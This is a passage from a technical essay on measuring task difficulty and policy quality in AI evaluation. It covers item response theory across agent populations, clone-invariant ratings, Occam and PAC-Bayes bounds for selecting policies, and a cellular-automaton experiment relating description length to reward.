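Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Since the same models and scaffolds appear in different combinations across benchmarks, this puts all the tasks on one scale.

A simple failure rate is easier to calculate, but it falls whenever the population of agents improves. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that difficulty should also depend on the capability of the agents that fail, and finds that 12 models with varied abilities are enough for stable estimates. Item response theory corrects for a stronger population in this way if a single number describes ability well.

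It often does, but not perfectly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark with images. *RIDE* (2025) compares estimates from 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions with human ratings of difficulty. The correlation was 0.34 with all the models and 0.28 with only Qwen models. The drop is small, and the smaller number of models could explain some of it.

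Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, tested the effect of the population more directly. They took 125 coding agents that had all attempted the same 500 software repair tasks, split them into two groups in several ways, and compared how the tasks ranked by failure rate in each group.

| How they divided the agents | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic models | 0.808 |
| One common scaffold or any other | 0.914 |
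| Earlier or later submissions | 0.921 |
| Higher or lower overall success | 0.894 |

The order of the tasks hardly depended on the group. The lowest correlation came from groups of only 12 and 9 agents, whose failure rates are less precise. The failure rates themselves fell as agents improved, so Lee and colleagues treat a task's level of difficulty as specific to a population, and use two agents that have taken every benchmark to adjust the levels between populations.

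### Near-duplicate agents

A population of real agents usually contains many closely related agents. Suppose 5 of 10 agents solve a task. Adding 10 copies of one successful agent means that 15 of 20 solve it, so the failure rate falls from 50% to 25%, although the population contains no new behaviour.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models on a public leaderboard. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. This shows that the estimates are precise for this population, but it is weaker evidence about other model families, because the two halves contain many models from the same families.

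Some rating methods are designed so that exact copies have no effect. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as clone-invariant if adding a copy of any strategy leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. Neither a plain average over opponents nor Elo, the rating system used in chess, has this property.

One method treats an evaluation as a game with three players. Two players each choose a model and receive its lead over the other's model on a task. The third chooses the task and receives the size of that lead, so it prefers tasks that separate the models. The method considers joint distributions of choices from which no player would gain by switching to a fixed choice, known as coarse correlated equilibria, and selects the one that makes switching least attractive. A model's rating is the expected gain or loss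 from switching to it. Adding a copy of an existing choice leaves the ratings unchanged, because it only repeats a condition that the distribution already has to meet.

Marris and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same choice. They drew populations of strategies that mix the three moves. The plain average put rock first when the population was evenly spread and scissors first when most strategies were close to paper. Deviation ratings scored all the strategies equally in both cases. On LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, four models with different strengths tied for first place.

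They also ran a selection process much like the Darwin-Wallace one. Starting with eight random policies for each player, they repeatedly rated the policies, discarded the bottom quarter and drew random replacements. Selection by deviation rating moved the population towards equilibrium both in a game where one player's gain was the other's loss and in a game with partly shared interests. Selection by average payoff did so only in the first game. This suggests that selecting by average reward, as the death formula does, can fail to move a population towards equilibrium, though the evidence comes from just two games.

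The proof covers exact copies and mixtures of existing strategies, but not retrained models that behave slightly differently from the original. Most of the related models on a public leaderboard are retrained models of this kind.

There is also an argument for counting copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that if copies of a task have no effect, an evaluator cannot give important tasks more weight. The same applies to policies. If 90% of the agents a system will meet run the same policy, that policy should make up 90% of a test population meant to represent those encounters. In the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a policy's frequency is the only record of its success. Removing duplicates makes more sense when they reflect something other than success, such as how easy a model is to download and modify.

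### Agents unlike the population

Estimates from a population may not apply to agents outside it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) observes that item response theory works well for people because human samples are fairly stable over time, whereas the results for AI systems change whenever new models are added to the population.

The problem is most serious for tasks that nobody has solved. If every agent fails a task, raising b always improves the model's fit, so the data put no upper limit on the task's difficulty. CWE-bench has an estimated 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) that even its strongest agent would probably fail more than half the time. Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet.

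Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, concludes that populations cannot reveal the difficulty of unsolved tasks, and returns to description length. He revives his letter-series test with a small language model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine. Each item is a sequence to continue, and he starts from the rule that generates it, so the answer is known even if no examinee can find it. The difficulty is the lowest value found for

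−log₂ P(hint | visible sequence) + log₂(tokens used)

over hints that enable the small model to continue the sequence correctly. A hint with a probability of 1/1,024 that leads to 4,096 tokens of reasoning gives a difficulty of 10 + 12 = 22 bits.

Of 151 items, 51 passed all his checks. Across 12 language models, difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a fitted success rate below one third on items rated at 190 bits or more. The hardest item was rated at 380 bits. A weak model can therefore help to construct and grade items that a much stronger one usually fails, although few items were this difficult. For the ten models also in Epoch AI's index, the two measures of ability had a correlation of 0.76.

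This method does not need a population of test-takers, but human culture still affects the scale. The human writing that Qwen3-14B was trained on determines which hints it assigns high probability, and Hernández-Orallo lists the bias towards English and Western culture as a limitation. The scale also depends on the choice of model, since a smaller one from the same family could certify only 32 items and tended to rate them as more difficult.

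Defenders of reference populations can reply that most tests are for agents similar to existing ones. The stable rankings that Lee and colleagues found support this for coding agents, including between weaker and stronger ones. But all their agents used language models, so the rankings are weak evidence of how hard the same tasks would be for a random short program. Success rates among random short programs would likewise be weak evidence about coding agents.

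## The case for preferring simple policies whatever their typical reward

When policies are selected by their measured success in a limited test, luck affects the measurements. This is a reason to prefer short policies even when length and reward are unrelated. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in an online discussion whether Occam's razor applies to choosing actions as well as to forming beliefs, and this argument is one of several answers.

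### Occam's razor for actions

Demski started from the practical advice to keep one's rules of conduct simple and check regularly that exceptions have not made them too complicated. He found the advice plausible but could not see what theory would support it. For beliefs, the theory is straightforward. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one hypothesis lowers that of others. Short codes are scarce for the same reason, so it makes sense to keep them for the most probable hypotheses. Expected utilities have no fixed total, so if a tester discovers that "copy the observation" earns 1 instead of 0.9, the value of "always answer 0" stays the same. Decision theory also makes no distinction between a policy stored as a huge table of observations and actions and a one-line rule that produces the same behaviour.

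Kosoy answered that simple beliefs lead to simple policies. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis M and follows the best policy for M. That policy can be described in at most K(M) + c bits for some constant c, for the same reason as in Hernández-Orallo's bound on the simplest best policy. If finding the best policy takes too much computation, the agent can use a heuristic h instead, and the limit becomes K(M) + K(h). For example, a 200-bit hypothesis and a 300-bit heuristic give a policy of at most about 500 bits.

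This explains why a sensible agent might end up with short policies, but the agent's preference for simplicity applies only to its beliefs. If two policies do equally well under the same hypothesis, the argument gives no reason to choose the shorter one. Kosoy also suggested a way to reason from policies back to beliefs. Some learning algorithms store a policy with an estimate of its future reward, and she treats the pair as a partial hypothesis about the environment, namely that the policy will earn at least that much. A simplicity prior over such hypotheses would favour short policies directly.

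Another participant compared the problem to looking for a lost key under a lamppost because you could not find it anywhere else. If a problem has no short solution, it is probably intractable, so you lose nothing by assuming that a short one exists. This resembles the reasoning behind Levin search and has the same weakness, since gradual improvement can lead to a long policy that nobody would reach by trying programs in order. It also applies only during the search, so it gives someone who has already found two good policies no reason to prefer the shorter one.

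Another proposal was to treat planning as inference. The agent assigns probabilities to its own actions, as it does to everything else, and then asks which actions are probable given that things go well. The prior over actions favours simple ones, so Occam's razor for actions becomes a special case of Occam's razor for beliefs. Demski rejected this because the prior is just an assumption, and he thought the resulting bias towards simple policies seemed more like a flaw than an advantage. The proposal's defender replied that any agent that plans ahead must include its own actions in its model of the world, and that the method seems to work well in practice.

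The coin-copying task supports Demski. Under the simplicity prior, "always answer 0" has a weight of 8/11 and "copy" has 2/11. If the agent conditions on giving one correct answer, the unnormalised weight of "always answer 0" falls to 4/11, because it is right half the time, and it remains twice as probable as "copy". With a condition this weak, the prior makes the agent favour the worse policy even though it knows exactly how good both are. If the agent conditions on ten correct answers in a row, the probability of "copy" rises to 99.6%, so the prior hardly matters when the condition is strong.

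Demski had also assumed that engineers penalise complexity in policies as they do in predictive models. Another participant corrected him. Three leading reinforcement learning algorithms, A3C, PPO and SAC, instead add a bonus for entropy, which rewards a policy for varying its actions. Engineers do often penalise large weights in reinforcement learning networks, but mainly in networks that predict something, such as future reward. This participant doubted that there was an Occam's razor for actions as such. (Entropy is not the opposite of simplicity, though, since a program that chooses every action at random can be very short.)

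The same participant suggested that simple policies might help when an agent must be predictable to other agents. This is an advantage, but it works by changing the reward, because others respond differently to an agent they can understand. The advantage also depends on how easily those agents can describe the policy, and their language may differ from that of the tester's reference machine.

### How much a measured reward can mislead

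The most useful answer in the discussion concerned noise in estimates of a policy's value. Many learning algorithms choose the policy with the highest estimate, which is often high because of luck. Suppose 1,024 policies each have a true success rate of exactly 50% per episode (one complete run of the task). A tester runs each policy for 100 episodes and picks the one with the most successes. Its measured success rate will typically be about 66%. With only eight policies, it would be about 57%. Searching fewer policies reduces this error but risks excluding the best one.

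A standard calculation gives the size of the error for each description length. Let V(π) be the true expected reward of policy π, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let V̂(π) be its average over m independent episodes. For a single policy that the tester chose in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ |V̂(π) − V(π)| > ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

The tester wants a guarantee that covers every policy at once and fails with a probability of at most δ. To get it, the tester divides δ among the policies and allows policy π a failure probability of δ · 2^(−K(π)). By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most δ, even with infinitely many policies. Setting the right-hand side above equal to the share for π and solving for ε gives

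ε(π) = √[ (K(π) ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ]

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's true value lies within ε(π) of its measured value. This is an Occam bound. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

| Description length | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.02 |
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 |

Above about 29,000 bits the margin exceeds 1, and the guarantee is empty.

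Suppose a 100-bit policy averages 0.80 in the test and a 1,000-bit policy averages 0.90. The tester can guarantee 0.74 for the short policy but only 0.71 for the long one, so a cautious tester would choose the short one. More testing removes this preference. If the averages stay the same, the long policy has the better guarantee after about 16,000 episodes, and after 100,000 the guarantees are 0.78 for the short policy and 0.84 for the long one.

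The proof does not require any link between description length and reward. The only fact it uses about K is that the weights 2^(−K) sum to at most 1, so the guarantee is just as valid for any other weights p(π) with this property, provided ln(1/p(π)) replaces K(π) ln 2. The bound therefore justifies having some prior but not simplicity in particular, since a tester could instead give most of the weight to policies written by a certain programmer, or to policies whose names begin with a certain letter.

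The tester must fix the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could assign a weight of one half to whichever policy scored best and claim a tiny margin for it. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* discusses the equivalent trick for rules that classify data. Someone who has already seen the data can always name a rule that fits it perfectly and define a class containing only that rule. The guarantee does not cover this choice, because it describes what will probably happen under a plan made in advance.

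The margin also depends on how the tester uses the episodes. Suppose they use 5,000 episodes to choose a policy and then run only the chosen policy on the other 5,000. The second test involves no selection, so the margin is 0.02 whether the policy is 100 bits long or 100,000. Sterkenburg notes that machine-learning practitioners normally check a selected rule on separate data. The Occam bound matters most when the same episodes must be used both to choose the policy and to test it. Even with separate data, a search among too many policies can select a mediocre one that happened to score well, although the second test will probably reveal this.

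### Testing many policies on the same data

The bound assumes that each policy has a result from m episodes. Running a million policies for 10,000 episodes each would take 10 billion episodes. In the coin-copying task, one recording of the coin is enough to test every policy, because the coin does not react to the agent. Most environments react to the agent, so a recording of one policy helps little in judging another that soon acts differently.

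Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, solve this for environments that a tester can simulate. Starting from the initial state, the tester simulates one outcome for each possible action, then one outcome for each action that could follow, and so on. This produces a tree of possible histories. A deterministic policy follows a single path through the tree, so the same tree can be used to test any such policy. For a finite class of policies Π, the number of trees needed to estimate every policy's value to within ε is of the order

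(V_max / ε)² · ( ln|Π| + ln(1/δ) )

where V_max is the highest possible total reward. The proof bounds the error for one policy and then adds up the failure probabilities, as above, but gives each policy an equal share. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) policies of up to K bits, so ln|Π| is about K ln 2, and the number of trees grows in proportion to K. Testing each policy separately would require a total that grows in proportion to 2^K.

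The trees can be enormous. If each reward is at most 1, future rewards lose 10% of their value per step and the tolerance is 0.1, a tree must be about 51 steps deep, which with two actions gives it over 10¹⁵ nodes. Kearns and colleagues avoid most of this work by building only the branches that the policies under test reach, so testing one policy takes about 51 steps per tree. They also mention work by Ng and Jordan on simulators whose random numbers the tester can fix in advance. Running every policy with the same random numbers gives a similar guarantee without the exponential growth as the number of steps increases.

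Kearns and colleagues extend the result to infinite classes by replacing ln|Π| with a term based on the VC dimension. For a class of policies that choose between two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of histories for which the class contains every possible pattern of choices. For example, the class of policies that compare a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold has a VC dimension equal to its number of parameters. A policy in this class can have an infinite description length, because its weights may be real numbers that no program can compute, yet the tester still gets a finite margin. A short description is therefore sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary.

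### Guarantees for a mixture of policies

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution over policies. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The tester fixes a prior w, looks at the test results, and then chooses any distribution ρ from which to draw the policy that will be used. One simple form is

E_ρ[V] ≥ E_ρ[V̂] − √[ (KL(ρ‖w) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ]

where KL(ρ‖w) measures how far ρ departs from the prior. If ρ always selects the same policy and w is the simplicity prior, KL(ρ‖w) is at most K(π) ln 2, and the result is almost the same as the Occam bound.

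The bound improves when there are many good policies. In the earlier example, there are 64 good policies of 12 bits each, in a population whose weights 2^(−K) sum to 1. Selecting one of them contributes 12 bits to the bound. Drawing from all 64 with equal probability contributes only 6 bits, because their total weight is 1/64. In general, drawing from a set of total weight W according to the prior contributes log₂(1/W) bits. Hernández-Orallo's difficulty by sampling and Kosoy's score for an agent are both based on this quantity, which here also determines how much evidence a tester needs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, accordingly concludes that PAC-Bayes bounds are most valuable when the class of policies is large but the good ones lie close together.

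Applying these bounds to controllers took some time, because the steps of an episode depend on one another. Mahdi Fard and Joelle Pineau derived PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning in 2010, but these became too loose to be informative in tasks with distant rewards. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a bound that takes account of the mixing time, which is the number of steps before the starting state has almost no influence on the current one. They first limit how much any single step can affect the average return. With T episodes, rewards up to R_max and a discount factor of γ, changing step h alters the average by at most

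γ^(h−1) · R_max / T

They then combine these limits using an inequality designed for sequences of dependent states. The bound also covers episodes recorded under a different policy, weighting each one by how much more likely the new policy would have been to produce it. Capping very large weights can only lower the estimated return, so the guarantee stays valid but becomes more conservative. Their algorithm, PB-SAC, recalculates the bound during training and uses it to guide exploration. On several continuous control tasks, it produced informative guarantees and performed competitively with existing methods.

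In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) run a trained policy for a small number of evaluation episodes. They divide the results into portions and build the bound in stages, using what they learn from one portion as the prior for the next. On simulated locomotion tasks, the bounds became much tighter with more stages and were tightest for the most expert policies.

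These methods do not depend on description length. Tasdighi and colleagues explain that the difference between the prior and the final distribution largely determines how tight a PAC-Bayes bound is, so the best prior already favours what the learner will end up choosing. Zitouni and colleagues also see an advantage in letting the prior draw on earlier tasks. Choosing a prior this way is closer to weighting policies by success than by simplicity. It is legitimate as long as the prior and the guarantee are computed from separate data.

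### The dispute over Occam algorithms

Philosophers have debated whether a similar theorem justifies Occam's razor itself. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published it in 1987 under the title "Occam's Razor". It concerns a learner who sees m examples that an unknown rule has labelled, and tries to find that rule. An Occam algorithm quickly finds a rule that fits all the examples and has a length of at most

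ℓ^c · m^α bits, with c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1

where ℓ is the length of the true rule. The algorithm does not have to find the shortest rule that fits, which is often computationally intractable.

Suppose this limit is L bits. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) rules within the limit, so the chance that any bad one fits is at most

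2^(L+1) · (1 − ε)^m

With L = 100, 1,500 examples are enough to be 95% sure that a rule fitting all of them has an error rate of 5% or less. Because α is below 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the learner eventually has enough examples.

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Herrmann objected that the proof uses only the number of rules, not their simplicity. He proved a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers an equally large set of the most complex rules and needs the same number of examples. This theorem would support preferring complex rules as much as the original supports preferring simple ones. On his reading, successful learning depends on considering a small enough set of rules and on that set containing one close enough to the truth. He calls the second condition an unstated assumption on which the result mostly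 depends.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that an Occam algorithm does not need this assumption. Its length limit is never below the length of the true rule, so the true rule is always among the candidates. A learner who doesn't know that length can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit step by step. The learner can't start with the most complex rules in the same way, because a program can always be made longer and there may be no most complex one.

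An Anti-Occam learner considers every rule above a certain length to be sure of including the true one. There are 2^(2^n) possible yes-or-no rules for n binary inputs. With 20 inputs, specifying one takes about a million bits, and excluding every rule shorter than 100 bits leaves almost all of them. The Anti-Occam learner therefore needs roughly 10,000 times as many examples as an Occam learner, which considers only rules of up to 100 bits. This comparison assumes that the true rule is short enough for the Occam learner to find. If the rule takes a million bits to describe, the Occam learner will need just as much data.

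In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010, later updated), Shalizi says that Anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined but depend on the choice of representation, as the original Occam algorithms do. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that dependence and argue that it reflects a fact about learning: finding a logical formula that fits the examples can be computationally intractable in one notation and easy in another. They also agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not make simple rules more likely to be true. They treat length as a convenient way to organise a search and hold that any other quantity with a lowest value could in principle serve.

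Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity as a bet with a large possible gain and a small possible loss. He considers 100 increasingly flexible classes of rules, each containing the one before. A learner who treats the largest class as a single set gets the same margin for every rule. Penalising the more flexible classes instead makes the margin about half as large for the 25th class and only slightly larger for the 100th. The learner can also see which class the chosen rule came from, and so whether the bet reduced the margin.

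The same calculation works for policies. Suppose a tester considers every program of up to 1,000 bits and runs 10,000 episodes. Equal weights give every program a margin of 0.187. If the tester instead weights programs by length, using up to 19 extra bits to state each program's length, the margin falls to 0.064 for a 100-bit program and rises only to 0.188 for a 1,000-bit program. This is a good reason to use unequal weights, but the same argument supports any ordering that puts a few policies first. Sterkenburg himself measures the simplicity of classes by their VC dimension, because the description length of a single rule depends on the language.

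As an extreme example of another ordering, Shalizi numbers all classification rules in a fixed order and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to the number of data points. With 200 data points, this leaves 46 rules, nearly all of them gigantic programs. The chance that any of these rules with an error rate of 5% or more fits all 200 points is below 0.2%. A learner who finds one that fits can therefore trust it, even though it is far from simple. Shalizi concludes that short rules generalise well because they are scarce, and that any other scarce set would work too.

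Shalizi's example is less of a problem for Kolmogorov complexity than for program length. "The rule with serial number 7^(7^7)" is a short description of a gigantic program, so the rule has low Kolmogorov complexity. The same applies to rules from any set that a short program can list in order, because a rule can be identified by its position in the list. Shalizi adds that a random set of rules would also work, and the objection doesn't apply there because a random set generally has no short description.

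The theorem behind the universal distribution implies that if another computable prior gives a policy a weight of 2^(−100) and takes 200 bits to describe, the policy's description length is at most about 300 bits. With 10,000 episodes, replacing that prior with the simplicity prior then increases the margin from 0.06 to at most about 0.10. The simplicity prior is therefore a reasonable choice for a tester who has no better prior and has enough data to keep this increase small. A tester cannot compute K exactly, but the bound also holds with lengths from any prefix-free code, and a poor code only widens the margins.

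## Whether description length and reward are related in practice

An Occam bound holds whether or not short policies earn more reward than long ones. A tester who samples policies still needs to know how length and reward are related, because the relation affects what the sample will contain. The answer depends partly on what "related" means, since in some tasks short and long policies earn the same reward on average but only long ones reach the highest rewards.

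### Three relations

For a given task, a tester can plot the average reward, the spread of rewards and the highest reward of the policies at each description length. The plot of the highest reward is the best-reward curve. Suppose a population has the same number of policies at each of three lengths, and at each length half of them earn the lower of two rewards and half earn the higher.

| Length | Rewards | Average | Spread | Best |
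|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 15 bits | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correlation between length and reward is zero because the average reward is the same at every length. But length and reward are not independent. Every 15-bit policy earns either 0 or 1, and any policy that earns 0.8 has 10 bits.

The implication holds only in the other direction. If K and R are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so

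Cov(K, R) = E[KR] − E[K] · E[R] = 0

Hernández-Orallo notes this asymmetry when he introduces the simplicity prior. A zero correlation doesn't even guarantee that average reward is constant. If the averages in the table were 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation would still be zero, although 10-bit policies would average four times the reward of the others.

The best-reward curve can also rise when the distribution of rewards is the same at every length, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. Suppose every policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, whatever its length. With 32 policies of 5 bits, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3%. With 1,024 policies of 10 bits it is 64%, and with 32,768 policies of 15 bits it is almost 100%. So a rising curve is no evidence that the typical long policy is better than the typical short one, or even that long policies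 vary more.

In many tasks, a policy's description length and reward cannot be exactly independent. If one policy earns more than all the others and the policies have unequal weights, learning that a policy earned the maximum identifies it and so reveals its weight. One of Hernández-Orallo's propositions about the number of draws assumes both independence and a single best policy, so it cannot hold exactly under a simplicity prior. It does hold on average if rewards are assigned to policies at random. Length then gives no advance information about which policy will be best, even though each particular assignment creates some dependence.

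### A correlation needs a sampling distribution

The size and even the sign of the correlation between description length and reward depend on how the tester weights the policies. In the coin-copying task, the correlation is −0.33 if the three policies count equally and +0.06 if they are weighted by the simplicity prior.

If there are infinitely many policies, the correlation between description length and reward has no value until someone chooses a distribution over them, because there is no obvious default like equal weights for a finite set.

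Under a simplicity prior over all policies, the ordinary correlation coefficient between description length and reward is undefined because the average description length is infinite. Each policy can be described by its position in a numbered list. A position written with k bits needs about 2 log₂ k further bits to mark where the number ends, so each of these policies has a weight of at least about 2^(−k)/k². There are about 2^k of them, with a total weight of at least about 1/k², and most have descriptions of roughly k bits or more. They therefore add at least about 1/k to the average length. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the average is infinite.

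A rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the lengths and rewards. Hernández-Orallo reports rank correlations, but these also depend on how he generated his policies. He gave every program size an equal share of the sample and counted each policy once, so his correlations describe that sample, not the same policies weighted by the simplicity prior he later used to calculate difficulty.

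### How long the best policies must be

Few theoretical results cover the average reward at each length, but one limits where the best-reward curve reaches its maximum. Hernández-Orallo proves that the shortest policy with the highest reward is at most about as long as the descriptions of the environment and the time limit t combined, so the curve must reach its maximum by that length. He proves the same limit for the simplest sequence of actions that earns the maximum. Neither result gives a lower limit.

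The best reward at each exact length also stays near the maximum from then on. A programmer can make the best policy's description as long as they like, without changing its aggregated reward, by adding complicated instructions that have no effect until after step t. The same is true of the worst policy, so at great lengths the rewards cover the whole range from worst to best. In the full set of policies, the best reward therefore cannot fall by much for long, and a sustained fall in a sample must come from how the tester drew the sample or from a restricted policy language. Hernández-Orallo instead suggests that the environment may be penalising complex policies if the best reward fails to rise with length.

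These limits apply to one task at a time. A policy that has to succeed in many tasks may need a much longer description, as Shane Legg showed for prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Such a predictor is a policy that earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and its average reward approaches 1.

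For any predictor p there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. To produce it, run p on the digits so far and output the opposite of its prediction. The program that does this consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence has a description length of at most K(p) + c. Now suppose that p succeeds on every sequence of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must have more than n bits, and so

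K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can handle all sequences of up to 1,000 bits must therefore have a description of roughly 1,000 bits itself.

Legg also shows that this is nearly enough. His predictor stores one number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that generate an infinite sequence. To predict the next digit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and waits until h of them have produced enough digits. It then copies the prediction of a program that agrees with every digit seen so far. The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting, because some programs will never produce another digit. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000.

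Some complex sequences are easy to predict. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 eventually succeeds on a million random digits followed by endless 0s. Others are hard, and for every n there is a single sequence with a description of little more than n bits that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn to predict. Both results concern the best predictor of a given length. A long predictor is not generally better than a short one, since the extra length may be a list of wrong answers.

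### The cellular-automaton experiment

Hernández-Orallo measured the relation between description length and reward in a small artificial world based on an elementary cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change at the same time. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Hernández-Orallo joined 21 cells into a ring, filled them with alternating 0s and 1s, and put an agent on the eleventh cell.

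The agent sees its own cell and the two beside it. At each step it can stay or move one cell to either side, and it can leave its cell alone, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Its reward depends on how many 1s are nearby. The two adjacent cells count for a quarter each, the next two for an eighth each, and so on, so the reward is always between 0 and 1.

Each policy is a list of instructions from a set of six. Two step back or forward through the agent's memory. Another two change a counter that selects the agent's movement, either by adding 1 or by adding the digit at the current place in memory. The last two do the same to a counter that selects what happens to the cell. Four instructions are enough to make the agent walk to the right and set each cell it visits to 1. The language is not universal, and every program ends.

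He tested four rules, numbered 184, 110, 122 and 164. For each rule he ran 1,900 randomly generated policies and 100 random walkers, which choose every action by chance, for 300 steps each. He used compression to estimate K, as described earlier, and measured it in compressed instructions, each worth about 2.6 bits. In the first set of runs he reset the automaton before every policy.

| | Rule 184 | Rule 110 | Rule 122 | Rule 164 |
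|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Lowest reward | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Average for random walkers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Length of shortest best policy | 6 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Correlation of K with R | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Correlation of length with best reward so far | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

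The correlations between K and R are small and positive, so longer policies did slightly better. If length and reward were unrelated, a sample of this size would usually give a correlation within about 0.05 of zero. Of the four correlations, only Rule 110's is within that range. At the largest correlation, 0.17, length accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ranking of rewards.

#### Why the second correlation is so high

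The last row compares each length with the highest reward at that length or any shorter one. This running maximum can never fall as length increases, so its correlation with length cannot be negative in any task. It can also be high when there is very little improvement. If the maximum stays level for stretches of g₁, g₂, … lengths, out of n lengths in total, the rank correlation is

ρ = √[ 1 − Σ(g³ − g) / (n³ − n) ]

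If reward improves only once, halfway through 20 lengths, ρ is 0.87, however small the improvement. That is higher than three of the four values in the table. A correlation of 0.84 therefore doesn't show that reward improves steadily with length.

The best reward at each exact length would be more informative, because it can fall as length increases. In an invented example with about 50 policies at every length, Hernández-Orallo finds a correlation of 0.73 for this measure. The comparison would be less fair in the experiment, because most of the policies had estimated lengths between 5 and 10. Lengths with more policies would tend to have a higher best reward, even if all the policies came from the same distribution.

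#### The effect of the language

Hernández-Orallo suspects that the small positive correlations come from the order of the actions in his policy language. In a footnote, he places the instructions that set cells to 1 before those that set them to 0, but his definition of the actions has the opposite order. Under that definition, a program has to add 1 to the counter twice to write a 0 and three times to write a 1. Since agents earn reward for nearby 1s, this order would help longer programs, which fits the correlations. Swapping the two actions and repeating the runs would test the explanation. If it is correct, the correlations come from the reference language and are little evidence about the automata.

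#### A larger sample

In a second set of runs, Hernández-Orallo did not reset the automaton between policies, so each policy began with the cells as the previous one had left them. He tested 1,900 policies this way, and then 9,500. The table lists the result for the smaller sample first.

| Rule | Correlation of K with R | Length of shortest best policy | Difficulty at zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
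| 184 | 0.08, 0.06 | 3, 5 | 4.88, 5.44 |
| 110 | 0.01, −0.02 | 7, 15 | 8.90, 12.42 |
| 122 | 0.16, 0.11 | 5, 5 | 8.01, 8.73 |
| 164 | 0.11, 0.07 | 7, 7 | 8.81, 10.54 |

The correlations fell slightly, but some of the measures that depend on the best policy changed a lot. For rule 110, the larger sample contained a policy that earned 0.81, compared with a previous best of 0.74. This raised the estimated difficulty from 8.90 to 12.42, or from about 480 draws to about 5,500. The smaller sample could not have produced an estimate of 12.42, because it had only 1,900 policies, which limits the estimate to log₂ 1,900, or 10.9.

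Hernández-Orallo considers his difficulty measure more robust than the length of the shortest best policy, especially at tolerances of 0.05 and 0.10. He is right for rules 184 and 122, where the difficulty at those tolerances changed by less than 0.6. For rule 110, it still rose by more than 2 at both tolerances. At a tolerance of 0.25 it rose from 3.10 to 8.87, because the new best policy's reward was so high that even this tolerance required a reward of about 0.75, which no policy in the smaller sample had reached.

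#### What a correlation leaves out

Under rule 184, rewards clustered near 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, and almost no policies of any length scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Reward depended on whether a policy behaved in one of a few ways and did not rise gradually with length, so a single correlation coefficient cannot describe the pattern.

The results also changed when Hernández-Orallo measured the complexity of each agent's 300 actions instead of its policy. Agents with more complex action sequences had less varied rewards, and the best rewards fell as complexity rose. He attributes this partly to how few policies produce complex actions. The most complex sequences typically came from the random walkers, whose rewards stayed close to the average.

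### Random programs and random networks

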